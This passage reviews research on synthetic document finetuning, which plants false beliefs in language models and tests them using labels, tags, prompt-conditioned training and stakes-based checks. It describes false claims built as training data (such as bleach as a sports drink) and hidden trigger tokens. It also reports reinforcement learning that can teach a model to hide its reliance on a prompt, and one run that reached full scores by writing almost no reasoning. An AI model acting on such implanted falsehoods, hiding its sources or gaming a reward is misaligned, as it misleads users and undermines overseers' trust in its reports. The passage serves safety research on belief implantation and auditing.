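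A closer control would be a model that had learned in training to act on a claim it had also learned was false. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* comes near to this. It used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B that a certain claim is false but that "Qwen3" believes it, then tested whether the model acted as if the claim were true. The model did so to a moderate extent when the claim was harmless and much less when the claim would harm the user, a contrast that Lucassen also looked for with his bleach claim. When the same information was given in the prompt instead, the model did not adopt the claim at all. Training can thus get a model to act on a claim it has also learned is false, even where a prompt with the same content fails. A trained model that keeps acting on a claim after every prompted model has stopped may be doing the same.

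## Labelling the training documents as false or fictional

A researcher who wants a model to treat the 450°F documents as fiction could label them as fiction before training on them. Human readers are supposed to discount what they read under such a label. Stokke (2025) argues in *Fiction as a defeater* that a work's fictional status undercuts a reader's justification for believing its statements, unless something else removes the doubt. If models learned from text in the same way, labelled documents would leave them with a pretence or a cued world, and they would still give their old answer of 350°F.

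Several groups have trained models on documents labelled as false or fictional. Slocum and colleagues varied the label and the format of the text, and compared the effects on claims of different plausibility. They wanted to know whether SDF would still work on future models that notice the documents are false.

### Warnings at the top of each document

In the simplest version, Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a sentence calling it "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". This sentence doesn't specify which of the document's statements is false, so a longer version added a summary of the universe context and identified which parts were false.

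Both warnings lowered belief in egregious claims, such as the cake claim, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Naming the false parts did not change this pattern, so vagueness cannot be the main reason the short warning failed. A label that was hard to overlook, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", also lowered belief only in the egregious claims.

A warning might weaken egregious claims because the model's own knowledge agrees with it, or just because it makes the documents slightly worse training material. Egregious claims are also more sensitive to other changes in the training data, which is consistent with the second explanation. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000. Belief in plausible claims was as strong as before, but belief in one egregious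 claim, that reviewers skip code after an "ignore" comment, fell from 80 to 50 per cent on open questions. A control label of the same length with no bearing on truth, such as a copyright notice, would help to separate the two explanations.

When the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the models either do not use this ability during training, or use it and absorb the claims anyway.

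### Telling the model to pretend

One variant did stop the model from affirming the claims, including the plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with invented conversations, each starting with a system prompt. The prompt introduced the universe context with "This is a FALSE set of facts:" and then told the model that it "must pretend as if these facts are true during your conversation with the user". For testing, they removed the system prompt and asked their questions normally.

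The conversation format alone does not explain this, because conversations without labels implanted claims as well as documents did if the model also trained on the user's messages. Slocum and colleagues then put a falsehood warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The warning worked slightly better in the user's message, but in both places it weakened only the egregious claims.

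Placing the instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents, with a summary of the universe context, had a stronger effect than any other document label. It completely blocked the egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on Context Comparison, the test in which the model compares the true and false accounts side by side, but only the conversation version of the instruction blocked every kind of claim.

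| Format | Label | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | One-sentence warning, plain or conspicuous | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Documents | Warning that identifies the false parts | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Conversations | Warning in the user's message or the assistant's reply | Weaker | No change |
| Documents | Summary of the false account, with an instruction to pretend | Blocked | Not fully blocked |
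| Conversations | False account in the system prompt, with an instruction to pretend | Blocked | Blocked |

Slocum and colleagues think the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes whatever produces the role without changing the model's ordinary truthful character. The results fit this idea, but the experiment did not check it against the model's internals.

A simpler explanation is that when the system prompt supplies the whole false account and asks the model to go along with it, the model already predicts the assistant's replies well and has little left to learn from them. Lucassen's honey experiment showed that an untrained model told to pretend already gives the false answers almost perfectly. With the usual loss, training pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token,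 so the push shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the longer document warning also summarized the false account and the model still adopted the plausible claims. The instruction to pretend must matter too, perhaps because it makes the false replies easier to predict. Researchers could test this by measuring the loss at the start of training on the sentences that state the claim, with and without the instruction. If the loss with the instruction is already close to zero, the model may have learned almost nothing about the claim, in any role.

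A researcher could also run a behavioral test by asking the trained model to pretend that the false facts from its training are true, without stating those facts. A model that had learned the claim as part of a role might answer 450°F, while one that had learned nothing would have to guess. Restoring the original system prompt would reveal little, because any model would then pretend.

### Documents that already look synthetic

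Even without a label, the documents are not very convincing. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how synthetic a sample of 40 training documents looked. For most claims, it rated them highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with the warning, but training on the unlabelled documents still changed its answers.

The trained models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, including the one about the Kansas abortion amendment, they rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than ordinary web text. A model that had learned to treat the documents as fiction should not have become more likely to rate them as real. However, the ratings might also have risen because training made the style and vocabulary familiar, so they are weak evidence about belief.

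Extra rounds of editing to make the documents look more natural did not help much either. The original Llama model's ratings stayed roughly the same, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised documents as more synthetic than the drafts.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether knowing about SDF protects a model from it. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post by Wang and colleagues that described the method, with the test claims removed, and then on the synthetic documents. For another set, which they had already trained on the documents, they put the post in the system prompt. Neither step lowered belief in the implanted claims, so knowing about SDF is evidently not enough to make a model discount the false documents it trains on.

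### How a model can recognise a label and still learn the claim

The training loss suggests why. If $d$ is the label and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the document beneath it, the part of the loss that comes from the document's text is

$$L_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid d, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Every probability in this sum is for text that follows the label, so the sum has no term for a user later asking, without the label, how hot the oven should be. A model that predicts 450°F only after the label and a model that predicts it everywhere can have the same loss. The ordinary web pages in the training mixture add little difference between their losses, because few discuss oven temperatures for cakes.

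What the model learns for unlabelled questions therefore depends on how far each update spreads. Let $L_q$ be the loss on the answer "450°F" to an unlabelled question, so that a lower $L_q$ means the false answer has become more likely. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on the document, this loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_{\text{doc}}.$$

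The gradients $\nabla L_q$ and $\nabla L_{\text{doc}}$ describe how each loss changes with small changes in the model's parameters. If they point in similar directions, a step that makes the document easier to predict also makes the false answer more likely. The document and the question are both about cakes and ovens, and the model probably uses many of the same parameters for both, so the gradients are likely to overlap somewhat even if the document is labelled. The label would keep the claim out of ordinary answers only if it changed how the model processes the rest of the document enough to remove that overlap.

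When a model is asked whether a document is trustworthy, the warning is in the prompt and the question directs the model to use it. During training, the model instead predicts the next word of a text about baking, and whether the text is true hardly matters for that task.

This account is a hypothesis. Slocum and colleagues did not measure the overlap between labelled documents and unlabelled questions, and the account does not by itself predict that warnings will weaken belief in egregious claims but not in plausible ones. It does predict that a label will work better if the training data also includes unlabelled text that contradicts the labelled documents. An earlier experiment tried something close to this in an artificial setting.

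### Teaching a model which tags to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained models to associate one tag with reliable information and another with unreliable information. Their main experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They gave each person a random alias and wrote short definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so they had no meaning to the model before the experiment.

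In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. For 1,000 people, the definitions carried the reliable tag and the answers agreed with them. If a definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". For another 1,000 people, the definitions carried the unreliable tag and the answers contradicted them, so an answer might place an alias defined as Socrates in the UK.

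In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new people and aliases, with 320 people for each tag. No answers in this stage confirmed or contradicted the definitions. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked questions about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear across 20 repetitions. The model had learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well, so the training loss did not show that it had absorbed one set more than the other.

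The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage changed how the model learned in the second. The effect depended on how often the tag correctly indicated reliability. At 50 per cent, the tag had no influence, and at 95 per cent it mattered more than whether a particular definition agreed with the answers. Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size.

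Their gradient measurements fit the explanation above fairly well. Before the second stage began, they computed the average similarity between the gradient for each new definition and the gradients for the corresponding questions. For $n$ people with $k$ questions each, this was

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(\nabla D_i, \nabla Q_{i,j}\big),$$

where $D_i$ is a definition and $Q_{i,j}$ is a question about the same person together with its answer. The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning one of those should have done more to improve the answers. A different measure, the squared distance between the gradients, did not show this pattern, probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were also larger. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim to have established what causes the effect.

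Another of their tests is relevant to whether a model can store a claim as fiction. They trained a probe on the model's internal activations while it answered questions about an alias, to recover which tag had come with the definition. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but failed with the standard word order. In the standard setup, then, the tag affected how much the model learned from a definition, but the model was probably not recalling the definition later and rejecting it because its source was unreliable. A model trained on labelled cake documents might likewise retain the figure of 450°F without any link to the warning.

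The tags gave only limited control. In the first stage, the model absorbed something even from definitions that the answers contradicted, and did slightly worse on those aliases than on aliases with no definition. In the second stage, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages.

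Another version of the experiment skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. This is closer to labelling a document as false, because the model has already learned what these words mean. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who an alias referred to, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. Plain negation therefore had some effect on recall of the stated link, but no detectable effect on inferences from it.

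### From artificial tags to real sources and fiction

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which putting a fixed string in front of useful training documents improved a model's answers about them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues and a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues as showing that models absorb more from reliable sources. It interprets both results as a kind of inference in which the model adopts the hypothesis about its sources that best explains the rest of its training data.

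Models may still not respond to the ordinary signs of a good source. Slocum and colleagues looked for such an effect in SDF and found little. Swapping invented experts for famous ones made no difference, and neither did removing every named person and institution. Rewriting the documents in everyday language lowered some scores, especially on Context Comparison, but that test presents the claim in technical language, so unfamiliar wording may have been the cause. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, the rest of the data showed which tag was reliable. The SDF documents all supported the same claim whoever they cited, so the model had no comparable reason to rely on the names.

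Source credibility affects models more when the competing claims are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models given conflicting claims in a prompt consistently preferred the more credible source. Models are less good at ignoring unreliable sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable text to summarize, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. In one pairing, the unreliable text still influenced about 43 per cent of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

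*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models barely discount a suggestion from a source flagged as unreliable. Such a suggestion moved their answers about as much as a bare mention of the same option. A discount appeared only with the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and it remained small. SDF usually starts from an assistant but trains it on pretraining-style documents, where any caution it learned as an assistant may not apply. This could help explain why the instruction to pretend worked better in conversations than in documents, though neither study tested the idea.

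A model that can recognise something as invented may not use that knowledge, even within a single prompt. *Shared Imagination* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice questions about concepts that other models had made up. When asked directly whether a passage described a real concept, the models often recognised that it was invented. When the same passage came with a question that included the option that the concept did not exist, they chose that option much less often.

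Pretraining data contains a lot of real fiction, and models do not generally seem to mistake it for fact. One reason may be that fiction is recognizable throughout. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) found that a classifier could tell fiction from nonfiction with at least 80 per cent accuracy from a single sentence, rising to 90 per cent with five. A synthetic document with a warning at the top has only one sentence marking it as false, followed by several hundred words that look like a textbook or a news report. Stories about bakers who use 450°F ovens might therefore be easier for a model to keep separate from its beliefs than a labelled textbook chapter, but Slocum and colleagues did not test such fiction.

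A model carries some of what it learns from fiction into other text. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, one of which had fiction in its training data. The version trained on fiction was worse overall at predicting missing words in Wikipedia articles, but better at words such as "you" and "could". This result concerns language use rather than factual claims. *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying* (2025) is closer to SDF because it trained models on material about invented events. The models became better at answering questions about those events, and improved more with varied documents than with plain lists of the facts. These scores cannot show whether the models classified the events as real or fictional, since a person can answer questions about a novel's plot without believing it happened.

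### What a practitioner can expect from a label

A researcher who wants to implant a plausible claim has little reason to worry that the documents look artificial, at least with models like those Slocum and colleagues tested. A developer who must train on false documents without changing the model's beliefs should not rely on a warning at the top of the documents. The warning may make the model less likely to believe a claim it already has strong reason to reject, but it offers little protection against a false report of a recent vote, which the model is less able to detect.

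The best-supported way to keep the claim out of ordinary answers is to frame the material as conversations in which a system prompt tells the assistant to pretend. If the material has to remain in document form, the developer could add unlabelled text that gives the correct facts, so that the model is also trained on what to predict without the label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage suggests that contradictory evidence of this kind can teach a model what a label means. Their data was artificial and their effect small, so the developer would still need to test the model on unlabelled questions. Training a tag to switch a claim on, as in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), is a different use of labels and needs its own tests.

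If a model trained with SDF still uses a claim whose training documents were labelled false or fictional, it does not need the label to use the claim. This does not prove that the model believes the claim, because it may still depend on some other cue.

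## Tying the claim to a cue in the prompt

Researchers sometimes build a cue into the training so that they know which words in a prompt should bring out the claim. The simplest example is the short tag that Slocum and colleagues put in front of every synthetic document in their standard recipe. Unlike a warning, the tag is unrelated to whether the document is true. They use it to stop the trained model from raising the claim when nobody has asked about it.

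### A tag that controls when the claim comes up

Slocum and colleagues mask the tag during training. The tag $d$ stays in the model's input, but the loss omits the term $-\log p_\theta(d)$ for predicting it and counts only the document that follows. The model therefore learns only how to continue from a tag it is given. If the loss included the tag term, the model would also learn to write the tag and could then cue itself.

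They trace the unwanted mentions to the way the documents begin. So many documents open with the claim that the model learns to predict it at the start of any text, and this bias carries over to unrelated conversations. If the synthetic documents all follow a tag and ordinary web pages don't, the model can learn to limit the bias to tagged text. In their tests, mixing in web text reduced the mentions, and the masked tag reduced them further, especially on questions only distantly related to the claim. The trained models still raised the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

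In another test, Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been finetuned on something false and asked them to identify it. Models trained without the tag or web text sometimes named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when asked for something true that they had learned in finetuning. They therefore probably named it because it was prominent, not because they knew it was false. Models trained with both the tag and the web text could hardly ever identify the claim in a single answer.

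Tying the claim to the tag did not make the models much less likely to affirm it when asked about it. The belief questions that Slocum and colleagues print contain no tag, and the models still answer 450°F. The tag therefore affects when a model states the claim unasked much more than whether it accepts the claim, and this kind of training does not confine the claim to prompts that contain the tag.

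The tag may weaken other effects of the training, though. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) used SDF to give models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. Tagging the documents made the models much less likely to treat unrelated invented things as real, but it lowered the average score for showing the trained habit by 12.8 points out of 100.

Staff at Apollo Research reported in May 2026 that they had dropped the tag. They wanted their models to act on implanted claims during evaluations, but the models often recalled a claim when asked directly and ignored it when working on a task. One would expect this if the models had learned the claim but did not recall it then. Dropping the tag seemed to the staff to make the claims easier for the models to recall. In some experiments they also left out the web text.

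Apollo also tried making the documents resemble the evaluation. If a model has to restructure TypeScript code, a document saying that European regulators like defensive programming may not affect it, but a document about error handling in TypeScript services might. The most effective change was to put the evaluation's prompts in front of the training documents. This made some models write like web pages instead of assistants, and Apollo has largely stopped doing it. Adding the prompts also turns them into a cue, so a model that acts on the claim in that evaluation might not do so elsewhere.

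### Putting the claim itself in the tag

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger use the tag to state the claim, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Ordinary SDF, which they call per-fact SDF, needs a new training run for every claim. They wanted a single model that would believe whatever claim was in its prompt, so that safety researchers could try many claims without retraining the model for each one.

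Sutradhar and Roger's training data covers about a thousand claims, with roughly 500 documents for each. Every document follows a system prompt that contains the document's claim inside a tag. In one example, the claim is that Jupiter's Great Red Spot vanished in December 2026, and the document is a wistful article saying goodbye to the storm. They mask the system prompt, so the loss is again computed only on the document.

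A model could lower this loss by memorizing each claim, as in ordinary SDF. It could also learn the general rule that the text after a tag treats the tagged claim as true. Only the rule would help with a claim the model has never seen, so Sutradhar and Roger test the model by putting a new claim in the tag and then using the model as an ordinary chatbot. Some training documents support true claims, so that the model does not learn to associate the tag with falsehood.

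### Counting only answers that don't cite the prompt

A model that follows a tagged claim may just be doing what the prompt seems to ask. Sutradhar and Roger therefore count a response towards the belief rate only if it fits the claim and doesn't name the tag or the system prompt as its source. The rule also applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If the model writes "the provided facts state that" before using the claim, the response doesn't count, even if the rest of the reasoning is good.

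Results from the untrained model show why this rule is necessary. In one test on 80 new claims, the original Qwen3-8B went along with the tagged claim in 30 per cent of its responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent. Scoring the answers alone would have counted the full 30 per cent as belief, even though the model had not been trained on the claims.

Citing the prompt is fairly good evidence that the model is using the prompt, but weaker evidence that it disbelieves the claim. A person can cite a newspaper and still believe what it reported. The rule of treating such citations as disbelief is especially unreliable for claims about events after the training cutoff, because the prompt is the model's only source on them.

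An answer that doesn't mention the tag is also ambiguous. Sutradhar and Roger removed every document that contained the tag's name or similar words, because these would have revealed that the corpus was synthetic. The remaining documents therefore all assert the tagged claim without mentioning the tag. A model could learn from this to leave the tag out of its answers, whether or not it believes the claim.

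Some responses are hard to classify. With a tag saying that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, the model was asked how many years separated Facebook and Python "based on this account". In its reasoning, the model gave the answer as 11 years "as per the given account", and the judge counted this as belief without citation. The phrase may only echo the question, but a model working from a supplied premise would also write this way.

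### How far the rule extends to new claims

On simple questions about claims that were not in the training data, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Above 100 claims, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points.

The models trained on more claims were also trained on more text, because each claim came with 100 documents. But the amount of text doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, raising the number of documents per claim from one to 500 increased the belief rate only from 0.21 to 0.32. A wide range of claims probably makes it easier for the model to learn the general rule.

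The new claims in the main tests came from the same generator as the training claims, which could have made them easier, so Sutradhar and Roger also tested 50 false claims from two public datasets, including one that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. The belief rate on these was about 0.16 after 100 training claims and about 0.6 after 4,000.

They then compared the method with 25 models that they had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

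| Test | Prompt-conditioned SDF compared with per-fact SDF | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences and rough estimates | Nearly as high, except for after-cutoff claims | Cites the prompt less |
| Practical tasks | Lower, with far more citing of the prompt | Cites somewhat less, but still behind |
| Questions that take the truth for granted | Lower for every kind of claim | Slightly lower still |
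| Two rounds of push-back from the user | Lower | Higher, but still behind |

In the successful cases, the models' reasoning can look very much like belief. Given a tag saying that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, Qwen3-8B wrote that it remembered this and calculated the company's age from it. A smaller model, OLMo-2-7B, was told in a question that Apple's own history page says the company was founded in Cupertino in 1976, and it explained the discrepancy by inventing a rebranding campaign.

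In a harder test, Sutradhar and Roger asked a model whether the tagged claim was accurate, then twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted it. In a run with 80 claims, the original model held on to the claim in under 1 per cent of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47 per cent. The tag stayed in the system prompt throughout, so one would expect a model to hold on to the claim whether it treated the tag as a cue for a world where the claim is true or as an instruction to follow stubbornly.

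The larger Qwen3.6-27B gave a quite different result. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it followed about 90 per cent of new ones, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. In most of its apparent successes, it openly used the tag as its source. Size may not be the reason, since this is only one model and it also comes from a newer generation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the method will implant beliefs in more capable models. Sutradhar and Roger expect that stronger prior knowledge and better introspection could make beliefs harder to implant.

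### When the claim escapes the tag

A tag is useful as a switch only if the model stops using false claims when the tag is absent. An early version trained only on documents still went along with false claims at a rate of 0.56 without the tag. The rate for per-fact SDF was 0.10, presumably on claims other than the one each model was trained on, since these models affirm their own claim without any tag.

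Training on documents alone does little to confine the change to tagged prompts. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary instructions with answers written by the original model. These instructions had no tag, an empty tag, or a tag with a claim irrelevant to the question. They made up under 6 per cent of the training examples, but training on them directly penalized the model for changing its usual answers. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes a similar precaution in pretraining, where 10 per cent of the documents lacked the descriptive text that preceded the rest, so that the model could still handle plain text.

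The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered too. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates, and with the tag present, all three produced the same belief rate within 64 steps. Without the tag, the lowest rate left the model's answers at the untrained level, while the two higher rates made it affirm false claims. They chose the lowest rate, whose advantage appeared only in the tests without the tag.

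A model that behaves normally without the cue may still show the trained behavior when a prompt uses similar wording. The evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on bad behavior under a prompt that asks for it, so that the behavior will not appear under other prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well by default. The shorter prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the bad behavior, and prompts that mentioned writing code, including one that asked for secure code, brought it back to some extent.

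An invented cue can have the same problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special context, marked by a new token added to the model's vocabulary. They then trained the model to give risky advice in that context. Without the token, its rate of risky advice was 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But prompts similar to those used in training brought back some of the misbehavior even without the token.

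A prompt's exact wording may matter less than how the model processes it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back a suppressed behavior more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding is a correlation from two behaviors in one family of models, but it suggests that the cue may remain after a researcher deletes a tag.

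Training on prompts that resemble the trigger but should not elicit the trained behavior might help the model tell the two apart. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added examples with prompts that were not supposed to trigger the behavior. Leaving out the prompts that negated the trigger increased leakage on average, but the effect of leaving out neutral prompts was uncertain. Sutradhar and Roger's extra examples mostly use neutral prompts. They could add prompts that quote a claim and call it false, or that state it outside the tag, paired with the original model's answers.

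### Rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag

After the document training, the model still sometimes cited the tag. Sutradhar and Roger tried to stop this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each prompt and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A judge read each answer and its chain of thought, and gave a reward of 1 if the model treated the claim as true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. To keep the model's other behavior from changing, they mixed in ordinary prompts, on which they rewarded the model for matching the original model's answers.

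After reinforcement learning, the model cited the prompt less often on new claims and new kinds of question, and it matched per-fact SDF on some tests. It was also more likely to believe claims in unfamiliar formats. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's belief rate dropped from 0.77 to about 0.4 when Sutradhar and Roger rewrote the claim in the tag as a news article or a policy document. Afterwards, the rate was at least 0.69 in every format.

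This training directly rewards the behavior that the belief rate measures. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the training could teach the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believes the claim.

Their failed runs show that the worry is realistic. An early reward gave partial credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The model then followed the claim in 95 per cent of cases, but in 78 to 93 per cent of those it cited the prompt when asked directly about the claim. Reward can thus make a model follow claims almost perfectly while it still openly relies on the prompt. The later reward penalized mentioning the prompt, which was the only visible sign of this reliance. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 100 per cent by writing almost no reasoning.

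Better scores on other tests would be more convincing, but the evidence from those tests is mixed. Reinforcement learning raised the share of claims that survived two rounds of push-back from 47 to 55 per cent, but slightly lowered scores on questions that took the truth for granted. The reward favored sticking to the claim, so the push-back result is not fully independent of the training. Sutradhar and Roger also read the model's activations and found little sign that it represented tagged claims as false, which is harder to explain by the model simply not mentioning the tag.

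### Whether a claim held under a tag is a belief

If a model affirms a claim only when the prompt contains a tag, the claim does not meet the working definition of belief. The model can give the boiling point of water without a tag, but if the training has gone well, it returns to its original answer about the tagged claim when the tag is removed.

A looser standard may be reasonable, because for most chatbots the prompt is the only record of what they have learned in a conversation. Suppose a woman reads in a letter that her appointment has moved, then loses the letter and forgets what it said. Nobody would conclude that she had only pretended to believe it. A model that loses a claim when the tag is removed from its prompt may be in a similar position. If so, researchers should examine how the model treats the claim while the tag is present.

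The two Qwen models differ by that standard. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly reasons from the claim and names the prompt as its source, which is acceptance in Cohen's sense and probably instruction-following. The 8-billion-parameter model more often presents the claim as its own knowledge and invents reasons to dismiss the contrary evidence, as expected in a cued world. After reinforcement learning, we can no longer tell from its answers alone which description fits, because the training removed the citations that would have helped distinguish the two.

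This might be enough for an audit, because the tag can stay in the prompt throughout. But the model would have to act on the claim for the whole audit, and in Sutradhar and Roger's first trials, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

The method also gives researchers a control for cued worlds, as the instructed pretender does for pretence, because they know the cue and can remove it. If a prompt-conditioned model with the tag does as well on a test as a per-fact SDF model, passing that test doesn't show that the per-fact model has a belief rather than a cued world. Questions about consequences and rough estimates seem to fail to distinguish the two for most kinds of claim. Push-back and questions that take the truth for granted do separate the two models, but the gap may only reflect how much each had learned. Each per-fact model had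 trained on 10,000 documents about its claim, while the prompt-conditioned model had seen only a sentence in its prompt.

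## Testing whether the model acts on the claim when errors are costly

A model that is only pretending that cakes bake at 450°F should stop when the pretence would defeat a goal it has outside it, such as filling a cake order or keeping a user from harm. A task where errors have serious consequences could therefore expose a pretence. However, a model that believes the claim can also decline to act on it, because it is not confident enough given the stakes.

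### How sure a model must be

Let $c$ be the model's credence in the claim, meaning the probability it gives to the claim being true. Suppose that acting on the claim gains $G$ if the claim is true and loses $L$ if it is false, and that not acting gains and loses nothing. The expected value of acting is

$$cG - (1-c)L.$$

This is positive when $c(G+L) > L$, so the model should act when

$$c > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

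*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for when a model should answer a question or abstain, with the gain fixed at 1.

With $G = 1$, the model needs a credence above 0.5 to act on the claim if $L = 1$, above 0.9 if $L = 9$ and above 0.99 if $L = 99$. A model that is 95 per cent sure of the 450°F claim should act on it when $L$ is 1 or 9 but not when $L$ is 99, although its belief is the same in all three cases.

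A pretender may also gain something by playing along, for instance by doing what it seems to have been trained to do. If this gain is worth $R$, the pretender acts when $R + cG - (1-c)L$ is positive. The table uses made-up numbers to compare a believer with a pretender that privately gives the claim a 2 per cent chance and for which $R = 5$.

| Loss if wrong | Credence needed without $R$ | Value of acting for a believer ($c = 0.95$) | Value of acting for a pretender ($c = 0.02$, $R = 5$) |
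|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.90, so it acts | +4.04, so it acts |
| 9 | 0.90 | +0.50, so it acts | −3.80, so it stops |
| 99 | 0.99 | −4.00, so it stops | −92.00, so it stops |

Only moderate stakes distinguish a model that believes the claim from one that treats it as fiction. When little is at stake, both act on the claim, since playing along has almost no downside. When a great deal is at stake, even a model that believes the claim stops acting on it. Raising the stakes as far as possible is therefore a poor way to design the test.

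A researcher cannot know in advance which range of stakes will be informative, so the model should also be tested on a genuine fact at the same stakes. If it is 95 per cent sure of an ordinary fact about baking bread, it should refuse to act on that fact too when $L = 99$. A refusal to use 450°F at those stakes would then reflect caution and would not indicate whether the model was pretending to believe the claim. The refusal would count against belief only if the model acted on a genuine fact that it had seemed no more sure of.

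### Models often ignore the stakes

The rule describes an agent that weighs gains against losses, which language models often fail to do. Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave ten models questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers, ranging from 0.1 to 100 points, and let them abstain without penalty. The models were often wrong on very hard questions, so they should have abstained most of the time when penalties were high, but they still answered almost all of them. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference. Scores improved considerably when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence.

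How a prompt offers the option to abstain can affect abstention much more than the penalty does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models under a rule that made answering worthwhile only if the probability of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

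*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence helped predict when it would abstain, in all four models tested. A model might therefore be less likely to act on a claim when its confidence in that claim is low, even if the size of the penalty has little effect on its choices.

In the oven test, neither result is informative without a control that uses a genuine fact with the same stakes, wording and option to decline. A model that sets 450°F with a large order at risk may be ignoring the risk, and a model that declines may be doing so only because it has a button labelled "ask the baker". Penalty points in a quiz are a rather artificial loss. Harm to a user might work better, because developers train models to avoid it.

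### The bleach experiment

Lucassen, who ran the honey experiment, tried to use a harmful claim in this way. He trained the same Llama model, by the same method, on the false claim that bleach is an effective sports drink because its sodium hypochlorite replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. On the four standard tests, the original model again scored 100 per cent when he told it to pretend.

He then wrote questions in the style of ordinary users who were about to drink undiluted bleach. In one, a dehydrated user who has no Gatorade asks whether bleach would work for energy instead. The danger had to be very plain, because the original model would go along with the pretence if the bleach was diluted or the user's plan was less clear.

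Lucassen expected the trained model to endorse the bleach and all the prompted versions to refuse, but every version scored low. The highest score, 20 per cent, came from the model told to pretend. He considers three interpretations of this result.

- *The test is too hard for any model to pass.* He rejects this, because Llama readily recommends Gatorade, which it believes is a sports drink, and ought to recommend bleach if it believed the same of bleach.
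- *SDF does not produce real beliefs.* He takes the result as some evidence for this but remains fairly confident that it does, since models get most of whatever beliefs they have from training on documents.
- *He trained the model too little.* This is his main guess. He compares his three epochs on 10,000 documents with four epochs on 40,000, and thinks the bleach claim is extreme even beside other egregious ones.

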